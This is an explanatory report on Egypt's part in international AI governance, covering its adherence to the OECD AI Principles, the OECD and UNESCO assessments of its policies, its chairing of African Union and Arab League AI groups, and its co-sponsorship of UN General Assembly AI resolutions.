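# Egypt in international AI governance: the OECD, African Union, Arab League and United Nations

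## Who acts for Egypt, and what it accepted at the OECD and UNESCO

Egypt takes part in making international norms for artificial intelligence (AI) through several organisations. It has accepted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy states, though it is not a member. It does belong to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and to the African Union, the Arab League and the UN itself, all of which have taken up AI in recent years. Almost every text involved is non-binding, meaning that a government that accepts it makes a political promise that no court or inspector can enforce.

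At home, the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) leads on AI policy. Its minister chairs the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the Cabinet approved in November 2019 and which brings together officials, companies and independent experts, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* (2024). The Foreign Ministry speaks for Egypt at the UN and also raises AI elsewhere. Foreign Minister Badr Abdelatty promised stronger action on AI governance at a meeting with the Digital Cooperation Organization during the Doha Forum, according to Digital Watch's *Egypt reaffirms commitment to AI and digital transformation*. The planning ministry has a smaller role, housing the unit for Egypt's cooperation programme with the OECD.

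Egypt's first national AI strategy came out in 2021, though the OECD usually dates it to 2019. One of its four pillars was international relations, which aimed to give Egypt, the Arab world and Africa a place in global AI activity. In April 2023 the National Council launched the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI, with 13 general principles and 16 guidelines for applying them. President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi launched a second strategy, for 2025 to 2030, in January 2025; its targets include more than 250 AI start-ups and 30,000 AI professionals, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt developing AI strategy in cooperation*. In 2026 Egypt published a National AI Governance Framework with four risk tiers, which the government intends as groundwork for an AI law, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*.

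### How adherence works

Unlike some other OECD instruments, Recommendations do not bind the organisation's members. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* states that Recommendations "represent a political commitment to the principles they contain" and that governments are expected to do their best to implement them. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and the OECD revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. Non-members may also adhere to it. The OECD calls each one that does an "Adherent", and the same recommendations apply to it as to members.

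An adherent accepts ten items, the OECD AI Principles. Five of them concern AI systems and address everyone with a stake in them, above all the people who build and operate them:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- human rights, fairness and privacy
- transparency
- robustness and safety
- accountability

Under the transparency principle, for instance, people harmed by an AI output should get enough information to challenge it. The other five are for governments, which should invest in research, build data and computing infrastructure, create a suitable policy environment, train workers and cooperate internationally. The text is worded throughout in terms of "should", including the 2024 revision, which added points on disinformation, deliberate misuse and the environment, and a call for ways to override, repair or retire a system that behaves dangerously.

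After that, the main routine task is reporting. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each country to update a public database of AI policies. For example, Egypt's contact point added the entry for the OECD's *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) on 18 March 2026, and an OECD analyst revised it on 1 April. Governments also meet in the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance, which prepares guidance on the principles and compares countries' experience. A few countries get their own review.

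Little of this depends on adherence. At the start of 2024, 70 jurisdictions had contact points reporting their policies, but only 46 states had adhered (OECD, 2024). OECD members and partner countries of the parent committee nominate the working party's delegates, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*, and Egypt was already taking part in that committee's work by 2016. The review of Egypt grew out of a separate three-year cooperation programme, which Egypt and the OECD agreed in October 2021. Adherence itself mostly gave Egypt standing as one of the few non-members that had publicly accepted the text.

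The Recommendation contains no complaints procedure, inspections or penalties. The committee in charge must report to the OECD's Council within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that, but these reports cover the Recommendation as a whole. A state that ignored one of the principles would risk some embarrassment in a report but probably no other consequence.

### First Arab and African adherent, and a claim about the drafting

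Egypt adhered to the OECD AI Principles in March 2021, the first Arab and first African state to do so, according to the OECD. Forty-two countries had signed up almost two years earlier, the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as listed in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Saudi Arabia has since joined, so Egypt is no longer the only Arab adherent. Alriyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* puts the number of non-members that have joined at ten, including Saudi Arabia.

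Egyptian accounts claim more than this. Alaa El-Din reports in *Egypt partakes in drafting OECD Recommendations on AI* that MCIT took part in drafting the Recommendation, and Egypt Innovate, an innovation portal, credits the country with "a significant role".

According to the OECD's chronology, an expert group of more than 50 people worked out the principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's list of participants includes no Egyptian delegation. It does include officials or experts from three non-member governments: Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE is the only Arab government on the list, and its AI ministry hosted one of the meetings.

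The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy then turned the group's output into a draft Recommendation, which it approved at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD's *Egypt Country Programme* does list this committee among the bodies in which Egypt participates. A weak source, the Egypt Outsourcing blog post *Egypt partakes in OECD CDEP MSG meeting* (2016), describes Egypt as the only developing country on the steering group for the committee's 2016 ministerial meeting.

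In its 2024 review, the OECD wrote that Egypt "contributed to the final drafting", which is consistent with involvement at the committee stage. The review gives no example of wording that Egypt proposed, and it relies on MCIT for much of its information about Egyptian policy. The record does not establish that Egypt played "a significant role". Egyptian officials most likely commented on a nearly finished text in early 2019.

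### The OECD's review of 2024

The OECD published its review of Egypt on 14 May 2024. Two of its policy analysts, Celine Caira and Lucia Russo, prepared it from online interviews in 2022, a mission to Egypt that November and the OECD's own data. They used the 2019 wording of the ten principles to set out what Egypt had in place, look for gaps and compare the country with its neighbours and with places such as Singapore and Canada. The review was staff work under the auspices of the digital policy committee, not a peer review in the strict sense, in which other states question the country under review. Most of the people Caira and Russo thank by name come from government, universities and companies.

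The review is friendly in tone, but some of its findings are severe. The strategy had no public budget of its own. Officials told the reviewers that money had been available since 2020, but most of it went to MCIT, and that other ministries had no clear mandate for AI projects. The state's science fund issued two calls for AI research, in 2019 and 2020, offering grants of about $100,000, and then stopped. Of 562 active technology start-ups in 2021, 21 worked on AI. Venture capital for AI companies reached $79.4 million in 2022, which put Egypt second in Africa but well behind the leaders of the wider region.

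Skills looked worse, with only 1.8% of Egyptians having advanced digital skills, the lowest share among Arab states. LinkedIn data for 2021 showed more AI-skilled workers leaving the country than arriving. In a survey of recent graduates in information and communications technology, 73.7% of the men and 21% of the women had jobs. Officials admitted that they did not know what computing hardware suitable for AI the country had. Some companies and researchers reported regulatory trouble importing graphics processing units, the specialised chips used to train AI models.

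The legal finding is the most relevant to the principles. Egypt's 2020 Personal Data Protection Law gave MCIT six months to issue the regulations needed to enforce it. When the review came out, MCIT had not issued them and the supervisory authority was not operating. The reviewers called the missing regulations "a critical gap". The Charter for Responsible AI relies on the law for both privacy and accountability, so they questioned how those parts of the charter could work in practice.

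The reviewers describe facial recognition and camera surveillance as human rights concerns in many jurisdictions, but none of their recommendations deals with how Egyptian authorities use either.

To address these gaps, the reviewers recommended that Egypt give its strategy funding, targets and a timetable for reporting results. They said it should bring the data law into force and check whether its other laws suit AI. It should also assess its computing capacity, set up research centres and a national AI fund, and give ministries a budget and a mandate, such as one AI project each. They recommended writing guidance on the Charter for each sector and involving universities, businesses and civil society in applying it. The reviewers also urged work on language models for Egyptian Arabic and encouraged Egypt to keep leading in its regions, where it chaired the African Union and Arab League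 working groups on AI.

### What Egypt did about the recommendations

The clearest step concerns the data law. MCIT issued the regulations on 1 November 2025, more than four years late, according to *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026) by the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), an Egyptian rights group. The Personal Data Protection Centre now exists, but Digital Policy Alert's *DPA Digital Digest Egypt* found no official public source on guidelines or enforcement action by it.

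The second national strategy came out eight months after the review, with numerical targets and a plan for a national Arabic-language model, now called Karnak. The government has also supplemented the Charter with national guidelines for generative AI (March 2026) and for trustworthy and responsible AI, both listed in the OECD's policy database under the entry for the *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI*. All of this matches what the reviewers asked for, but it is hard to say how much of it they caused, since the 2020 law already required the regulations and the first phase of the old strategy was already due to end in 2023.

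In September 2026, Planning Minister Ahmed Rostom told the AIM Congress in Dubai that Egypt had begun "intensive cooperation" with the OECD on a five-year national AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy*). The strategy is meant to cover responsible adoption, public awareness, standardised government systems and secure data exchange. Rostom also wanted workers to retrain so that AI would not simply replace them.

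Egypt already had an AI strategy running to 2030. As MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Begins OECD Cooperation on Five-Year AI Strategy* pointed out, Rostom's announcement left it unclear whether the new work would strengthen that strategy, replace it or prepare for the period afterwards. The planning ministry made the announcement, not MCIT, which wrote the current strategy. The planning ministry is the OECD's counterpart for the country programme, so this may only be the programme's next round. It could also mean that two ministries are now planning AI policy in parallel. In 2024 the reviewers complained that ministries outside MCIT lacked a clear mandate, and a second strategy with no stated relation to the first would not obviously fix that.

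### UNESCO: the Recommendation and the Readiness Assessment

UNESCO's 193 member states unanimously adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is no more binding than the OECD text but goes further on human rights, recommending that governments assess the effects of AI systems on rights, set up oversight and provide remedies. AFTE mistakenly writes that Egypt "ratified" the recommendation, which is not a treaty and so cannot be ratified.

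According to the OECD, Egypt won a place on the ad hoc expert group that prepared the first draft of the UNESCO text, and later became the group's vice-chair. This role is better documented than the one Egypt claims at the OECD, because it involves a named office at the drafting stage. There is no comparable account of what Egypt argued for in the group or in the later talks between governments, so its influence on the wording is unknown.

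To help states apply the Recommendation, UNESCO offers a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which more than 70 countries have used to assess their laws, institutions and technical capacity. Egypt's assessment began with consultations in four areas (policy and legislation, culture and society, research and infrastructure, and the economy), according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation*. Benamara's (2025) *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* reports that MCIT and UNESCO's Cairo office launched the EU-funded report on the completed assessment in September 2025.

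The ministry held the launch before the report's text was public, so the first accounts of the findings came from the launch. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* lists achievements, including a speech-to-text system for the courts with accuracy above 96% and tools for early detection of common diseases. It mentions weaknesses only in one general phrase about areas where innovation and ethics need closer alignment. According to the article, the report's recommendations went into the second national strategy, which had come out eight months earlier. That is possible only if the assessors shared them before finishing the report.

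The assessment's lead expert, the lawyer Mohamed Farahat, has been more specific under his own name. In *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026), he judged Egypt ready to use AI in science but wrote that it still needed a comprehensive governance framework, a data protection framework and an ethical framework to prevent misuse. By then Egypt had a charter, a data law and, at last, the regulations for that law. His list suggests that he did not think these documents provided the frameworks he meant, at least for research.

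UNESCO and MCIT followed up in part between March and May 2026 by training more than 90 civil servants from 25 ministries, with European Commission money, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO trains Egyptian civil servants in responsible AI governance*. The training is also a small step towards meeting the OECD's request for AI literacy programmes in every ministry.

The closest Egypt comes to a role in UNESCO's regional work is another training programme. The Egyptian Gazette quotes the communications minister, Hindi, on a scheme with UNESCO for Egyptian government institutions and for partners in Arab and African countries. The scheme makes Egypt a host and provider of training, not an office-holder in a regional AI body. Khaled El-Enany, UNESCO's Director-General since November 2025, is a former Egyptian minister, but he answers to the member states together, so his decisions are not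 evidence of Egyptian policy.

### The objections of AFTE, and the government's reasons

AFTE's July 2026 assessment measures Egypt's AI strategies against OECD guidance, the UNESCO Recommendation and, above all, the European Union's AI Act. Its main criticism is that Egypt is extending AI to new sectors too quickly. The first strategy concentrated on education, agriculture, health and water. The second adds transport, energy, culture, tourism, urban planning and the judiciary, without a public evaluation of the first. The OECD advises governments to start with low-risk uses and expand slowly.

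AFTE is most concerned about the use of AI in courts. Egyptian courts already use software to transcribe speech. The second strategy goes much further, adding legal assistance during trials and an "assessment of cases and claims" based on the law and earlier judgments. AFTE also objects to plans to gauge public opinion with AI, which it fears could become surveillance in a country where the state already controls public opinion in various ways. It wants rights that citizens can enforce, whereas the Charter and the guidelines mostly refer to rights in general terms. It also found that consultations included companies, technical experts, government institutions and international initiatives, but not parliament or civil society.

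The points about remedies and impact assessments rest on the OECD and UNESCO texts, which Egypt has accepted. Egypt never signed up to the EU's AI Act, so falling short of it does not breach a commitment. The Charter itself calls for ways for people to challenge an AI system's decision, but AFTE argues that Egypt has yet to turn such language into obligations that anyone could invoke.

Egyptian officials told the OECD's reviewers why they were holding off on a general AI law. They feared that it would deter domestic and foreign investors while the industry was still small, and that complex rules would burden start-ups more than large companies with legal departments. They considered existing laws on privacy, data and consumer protection sufficient for now, and wanted to train policymakers first because a law that few people understand would achieve little. They were also wary of protecting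 data so strictly that developers could not train systems on it. Officials presented the Charter partly as a signal to investors and, in Egypt Innovate's account, as a way to raise the country's position in AI readiness rankings.

These are ordinary arguments for a country at Egypt's stage, and other governments make them too. They were weaker while the data law, one of the laws that officials called sufficient, could not be enforced. The government has since partly moved away from them. By August 2025 the head of parliament's communications committee was saying that the government had prepared an AI bill, and the 2026 framework is supposed to inform one. None of the stated reasons explains the narrow consultations. Consulting parliament and civil society would impose no compliance costs on start-ups, and the OECD had already urged more engagement with civil society in 2024.

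## Chairing the African Union and Arab League groups on AI

Egypt joined the OECD's work on AI principles late in the drafting, if at all, but it was involved from the start in the AI work of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, and the Arab League, which has 22. It proposed an expert group on AI in each organisation in 2019 and went on to chair both groups. Egyptian ministers now describe the African AI strategy as the work of an Egyptian-led coalition. According to AU documents, Egypt did start the process, but AU staff were in charge of writing the strategy.

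### How a regional text is made

In the AU, experts from the member states meet first. Ministers for communications and information technology then review the experts' report in a Specialized Technical Committee. What they approve goes to the Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, or to the summit of heads of state. The AU Commission, the organisation's permanent staff, prepares papers throughout the process.

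The African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019) shows these steps in practice. Experts met in Sharm El-Sheikh from 22 to 24 October 2019, and ministers met on 25 and 26 October. The ministers amended and endorsed the experts' report but wanted more time on a digital strategy for the continent. They gave governments until 8 November to comment and asked the Commission to finish the text a week later, for the January summit.

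Arab League texts take a similar route, from a working group to a standing committee of officials and then to the Council of Arab Ministers of Communications and Information. The officials met on 19 and 20 January 2026, according to AICTO (2026), the Arab organisation for information and communication technologies. The ministers met on 22 January, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy's *The Arab Ministerial Council for Communications and Information Systems* (2026). Ministers do not always attend in person. Muscat Daily's *Oman backs Arab cooperation on AI, cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Oman's ambassador to Egypt led its delegation.

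The chair of an expert group usually calls the meetings, proposes the agenda and decides which draft the members work from. These powers give the chair considerable influence early on, because most delegations will comment on a draft but few will write their own. The chair's influence declines later, when the secretariat or the ministers can change the text without the chair's consent.

Holding a chair is also weak evidence of special standing. Egypt chaired the bureau of the AU's ministerial committee as well, from 2019 to 2021, and got that post through regional rotation. Central Africa ceded the chair to North Africa, which nominated Egypt.

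### From Sharm El-Sheikh to the Continental AI Strategy

Egypt hosted the October 2019 session while President El-Sisi held the AU's rotating chair. In his opening speech Amr Talaat, then Egypt's communications minister, called for an African expert group to develop a common approach to AI and a framework for capacity building (training and technical help). The ministers agreed, and in the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019) they asked member states to set up a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a capacity-building framework for the continent, and a think tank to assess and recommend joint projects. Thirty-eight states took part, but the attendance list does not include Rwanda or Morocco, which both later sought prominent roles in AI.

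The declaration does not mention an AI strategy or give the group a chair or budget. However, the group's objectives already included an African AI strategy when it first met, in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies*. Members also compared the approaches of Algeria, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Uganda. Egypt hosted the second meeting as well, where the aims extended to data protection and AI regulation, according to Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group*. Amr Safwat, who manages African multilateral affairs at MCIT, chairs the group. According to RegHorizon's *Amr Safwat*, he also chaired the experts' bureau under the ministerial committee from 2019 to 2021.

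Four years passed before the ministers approved a Conceptual Framework on AI, in Addis Ababa in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations from 19 to 24 April 2024 (African Union, 2024) and had a draft ready for validation in May.

When the communications ministers met again, Minister Moorosi asked that global work on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) take account of Africa's needs, according to an African Union press release. The Executive Council then adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

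The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas:

- using AI for development, above all in farming, health, education and public services
- dealing with its risks, from biased systems and lost jobs to disinformation
- building up electricity, computing power, data and skills
- cooperating within Africa and abroad
- raising public and private investment

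Fifteen action areas follow from these. Much of the text concerns what African countries lack, including data in African languages and computers powerful enough to train large models. The strategy recommends that states adopt ethical principles and technical safety standards, but leaves lawmaking to them.

The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for national strategies, governance frameworks, training and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. Member states have "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy.

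### Who wrote the African strategy

The strategy's acknowledgements, which are the best evidence on this, list Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, as the leader of the work and Souhila Amazouz, a Commission official, as the coordinator of the technical team. Abou-Zeid is Egyptian, but she held an AU post and did not represent Egypt's government.

About 45 other contributors follow. Eleven are from the AU Working Group on AI, including Safwat, who is listed without mention of his chairmanship. Three are from AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, which had helped publish its own report on AI for African development in 2021. Most of the rest work for Commission departments, regional economic blocs and UN agencies. The last three, Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, have no listed affiliation and are presumably outside experts. UNESCO gave technical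 support, and the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also credits it with financial support.

This fits poorly with Talaat's statement in November 2024 that Egypt had led a coalition of about 20 African countries in developing the strategy. Rania Al-Mashat, then planning minister, claimed "a pioneering role" for Egypt in formulating it, according to *During an event on governance in the digital transformation era* (2025), from Egypt's Ministry of Planning, Economic Development, and International Cooperation.

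Egypt proposed the group, and the strategy traces its origins to Sharm El-Sheikh. The strategy's account of its history does not name the drafters of the 2023 Conceptual Framework, which defined the strategy's key elements. If Safwat's group drafted it, Egypt had more influence on the content than the acknowledgements suggest, but the account describes the group as one of several sources of advice to the Commission.

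### Carrying out the African strategy

Egypt hosted a meeting on how to implement the strategy from 19 to 21 November 2024. The year is inferred from participants' references to a first session in Paris in March 2024 and the strategy's adoption that July. The organisers called the meeting the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it is separate from the UN's later Global Dialogue. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, members of the working group met OECD staff, African experts and representatives of European research institutions to discuss funding, a roadmap and the principles of an African AI charter. The article reports no agreed text on these topics, so Egypt's contribution here was mainly to bring people together.

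Egypt also has a seat on the AU's Peace and Security Council, a smaller body that handles conflicts on the continent. The council held a meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, which UNOAU's *AUPSC Communiqué* summarises. Ahmed Abdel Latif, who directs a Cairo centre for conflict resolution, spoke there about using AI to predict conflicts and about the danger of false information, allAfrica reports.

That meeting led to an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. The group has nine members with four-year terms (TheCable, *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*) and reports every six months (African Union, *AU Advisory Group on AI*). Al-Mashat said that Egypt represents North Africa on it, which is plausible because the AU says the members include regional representatives. Egypt does not chair the group; its chair is Samson Itodo, who runs the civil society organisation Yiaga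 Africa (African Union Peace and Security Council, 2026).

By late 2026 the most visible progress was in national plans. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had published theirs, while South Africa was still at the framework stage (Williams, 2026, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans*). Kenya's plan is fairly concrete, with an implementation roadmap and a target of more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027. Ministers of the East African Community, a regional bloc, were considering a draft AI strategy in November (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

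It is hard to tell how much of this the AU caused. Six states, including Egypt and Rwanda (in 2023), published AI policies before the continental strategy existed. Governments elsewhere were writing AI strategies at the same time without prompting from the AU. The 2027 review should make this clearer if the AU sets up the readiness index and public dashboard that the strategy calls for.

### The Arab strategy and the ethics charter

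The Arab AI Working Group, also called the Arab AI Task Force, also dates from 2019. Egypt proposed it and led its formation, according to the OECD's *Arab AI Working Group* (2025), an entry supplied by Egypt's own contact point. The group's aims were a common Arab strategy, regulation that would encourage the use of AI, and guidance on applying that regulation.

The strategy took more than five years to complete. The Arab communications ministers adopted it in January 2025 at a session that Egypt hosted, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt proposes Arab AI Council to unify policies* (2025). The League's work now has five pillars: a charter for responsible AI, support for innovation, common rules on data, cybersecurity cooperation and digital infrastructure.

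Hoda Baraka, an adviser to Egypt's communications minister, chaired the group's 11th meeting near Cairo on 2 June 2025. Members saw the final draft of an Arab code of ethics for AI and discussed an action plan for the strategy. When the ministers adopted the strategy, it either had no action plan or had one that needed more work.

Ayman Ghoneim of the Arab Federation for Digital Economy told the meeting that no strategy would have a real effect without stable institutions to carry it out. He backed a proposal for an "Arab Alliance for Artificial Intelligence" with something like a permanent secretariat. He suggested funding it through interest-free loans, contributions in exchange for shares, or gifts of assets such as Arab-made AI models (Arab Federation for Digital Economy, 2025).

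It is unclear what happened to the code of ethics. Middle East AI News reported in August 2025 that the League had approved the "ALECSO Charter on Artificial Intelligence Ethics", named after the League's organisation for education, culture and science, that July. The same article also describes the charter endorsed in July as the League's own. Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt Proposes Arab AI Council to Strengthen Regional Cooperation* (2025) mentions a League ethics charter without naming ALECSO.

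There are probably two charters, which Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with AI assistance, treated as one. Baraka's group worked for the communications ministers, and ALECSO is not among the organisations named in the federation's report of the June meeting or in Egyptian Gazette's *Arab Academy hosts key AI meeting in Smart Village* (2025). However, the timing suggests a single text, with a final draft in June and approval in July, and no public source confirms either possibility. If there are two charters, Egypt's chairmanship is evidence of a role only in the one from Baraka's group.

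### From a ministerial council to a committee

On 27 August 2025, at an Arab forum on AI in the Egyptian city of New Alamein, Talaat proposed an Arab Council of Ministers for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. He argued that Arab states needed an institution to unify their policies and give them more influence abroad. The council would have given AI its own ministerial body in the League, alongside the one for communications.

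Five months later, again at a session in Egypt, the communications ministers created a smaller body than the one Egypt had asked for, even though Egypt had chaired the working group for years. The new body, the Arab Permanent Committee for AI and Emerging Technologies, works under the ministers' own council. There is no public account of why they chose a smaller body. Some governments may have seen no need for another set of ministerial meetings, or Egypt may have settled early for what it could get.

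The committee held its founding meetings in Cairo on 18 and 19 May 2026, according to the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026). It met again in July in Tunisia, where Egypt won the chairs of the groups on AI governance and quantum computing. Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026) dates the win to 31 July, but the Arab Federation for Digital Economy (2026) dates the meeting to 27 July, so 31 July may be the day the news came out.

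The committee has four other groups, on capacity building and partnerships, innovation, data and infrastructure, and emerging technologies. Each group elects a chair and two deputies from the member states. Vetogate's *إنجاز عربي جديد، مصر تفوز برئاسة فريقي حوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي والحوسبة الكمية* (2026) lists what Egypt's two groups will produce. The governance group will write an Arab framework for AI governance, technical tools to go with it, and a mechanism for putting the Arab ethics charter into effect. The framework and mechanism are for guidance only. The quantum group will draft a regional strategy for quantum computing, follow research abroad and look at uses in cybersecurity.

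Egyptian reports present the election as a sign of Arab trust in Egypt. The election keeps Egypt in charge of the subject closest to the old working group's mandate. But Egypt used to chair the only Arab group that covered AI as a whole, and it now chairs two of six groups. If the committee has replaced the working group, Egypt's formal position has narrowed somewhat.

### How the two regions compare

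The African strategy has higher political standing because it went to the AU's Executive Council, while communications ministers adopted the Arab one. Neither strategy is binding. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) treats the African strategy as an example of how states can agree on priorities and coordinate positions before the final stages of global negotiations, but points out that control over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated elsewhere. The Arab committee's stated tasks similarly include forming a common Arab position on technology for international meetings.

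Egypt's chairmanship probably mattered more in the Arab League than in the African Union. The AU Commission had its own officials to write the text and UNESCO to help. In the League, the Arab ethics code and action plan went directly to Baraka's group, and Egypt repeatedly hosted the meetings.

Both regions are short of money for AI. The AU strategy has no budget, only plans to raise funds, including a regional fund for responsible AI and two financing forums by 2030. It calls for African governments and companies to pay for most AI development themselves, but describes private African finance as still insignificant. At an Arab AI summit in Tunisia in September 2026, AICTO's head, Mohamed Ben Amor, called for Arab partnerships to ease the necessary investments, according to Xinhua's *بدء أعمال النسخة الثانية من قمة "الذكاء الاصطناعي نحو المستقبل 2026* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the United Arab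 Emirates are the Arab states best able to make these investments, including building the data centres that Egypt can discuss as chair.

Egypt's African rivals have mostly gone around the working group:

- **Ethiopia** hosts the AU's headquarters and held a high-level AI dialogue with the Commission in May 2025, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the AU's Champion for AI and digital health, as ENA's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* reports.
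- **Rwanda** hosted the summit that produced the AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board of the Smart Africa alliance, which set up an Africa AI Council that November, according to 35Nord's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).
- **Morocco** has an AI centre that UNESCO recognised in 2023, and **Kenya** has its detailed national plan.

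These efforts overlap more than they compete. Safwat represents Egypt on Smart Africa's steering committee, and the AU's infrastructure commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board. Still, a government or donor looking for the leader of African AI policy in 2026 would have found at least three candidates, and Egypt would not have been the obvious first choice.

The AU is ahead of the Arab League on implementation, mainly because it has a schedule with a review date and several of its larger members have national plans. Wide gaps remain in the AU too, and Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that AI has developed faster than safeguards at both national and multilateral level. The Arab region still lacks a harmonised framework for AI governance, according to the College of Europe (2026), which cites the UN's commission for Western Asia. Egypt's new governance group is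 now responsible for drafting one, though member states will be free to ignore it.

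## Egypt at the United Nations on civilian AI

Egypt chairs groups that deal with AI in the African Union and the Arab League. In the UN General Assembly, it is one of 193 members and has mainly added its name to other countries' drafts on AI. It has played a larger part in two specialised UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Human Rights Council, where it helped put forward its own texts.

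### How to read a state's position from a UN text

The General Assembly adopted its main civilian AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025 by consensus, meaning without a vote, so the record does not show which governments liked the texts and which disliked them but did not want a fight. Most governments that dislike a text stay quiet, but one that cares enough can distance itself from the consensus. China and India did so in July 2023, when the Human Rights Council called for more transparency about AI, according to AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023).

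Co-sponsorship is better evidence because a co-sponsor puts its name to a draft. The UN records whether a state did so when the draft first circulated or later, before adoption. Early sponsors may have influenced the wording, while late ones are endorsing a finished text. Sponsoring a draft at either stage is easy for a government, though, and popular drafts attract more than a hundred sponsors.

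A recorded vote shows each state's position, and any member can ask for one. States explain their reasons in statements, but Egypt often relies on those made by the African Group, the Arab Group or the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China. A group's statement is a compromise, so it shows what Egypt could accept but not necessarily what it wanted most. Authorship is the strongest evidence, because a state that writes a draft and defends it against objections has chosen the subject and spent effort on it.

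### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting. The resolution asks governments and others to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", and says that people's rights apply online as they do offline. It also urges states to develop rules for AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The resolution is not binding (Alper, 2024, *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence*).

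Egypt co-sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), but joined after the draft of 11 March. The resolution's library record lists 55 states on that draft, including Jordan, Morocco, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. Egypt, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the additional sponsors who joined by the day of adoption. Egypt therefore publicly backed the resolution, including its human rights language, but the list is not evidence that Egypt shaped the wording.

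Egypt was quicker to support China's draft three months later. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists Egypt as one of 28 original sponsors on 25 June. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July, again without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*.

The Chinese-led text covers only non-military AI and is mostly about the gap between rich and poor countries. It encourages states, especially developed ones, to share knowledge, train people, set up joint research laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". That last phrase is standard in UN texts and limits the request considerably, because the owner of a technology has to agree to hand it over and can set a price. The resolution also:

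- calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI
- encourages attention to multilingualism in the data used to train language models
- supports a central, coordinating role for the UN in international development cooperation
- asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity

The text provides no new money. It requires the Secretary-General to write the report "within existing resources" and leaves financing to governments and other donors.

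Egypt's timing probably does not reflect a choice between Washington and Beijing, even though only four states (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were on both original lists. China co-sponsored the American text, and the Chinese text passed with American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese draft also reaffirms the American-led resolution by number. A more modest reading is that Egypt signed early because it cared about capacity building, which fits its work in both regions and its effort to build an Arabic language model. No Egyptian speech on either resolution has surfaced that would settle the question.

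### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly went beyond general recommendations and set the terms for two new UN bodies, neither of which can make rules for states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss policy.

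Members adopted the text by consensus. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq said on behalf of the G77 and China that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations but had not given up its core priorities, above all capacity building and a real say for developing countries. The UN's summary reports no statement by Egypt and none on AI by the Arab Group, although Bahrain spoke for that group about Security Council reform at the same meeting. Egypt's position is therefore on record only through the G77.

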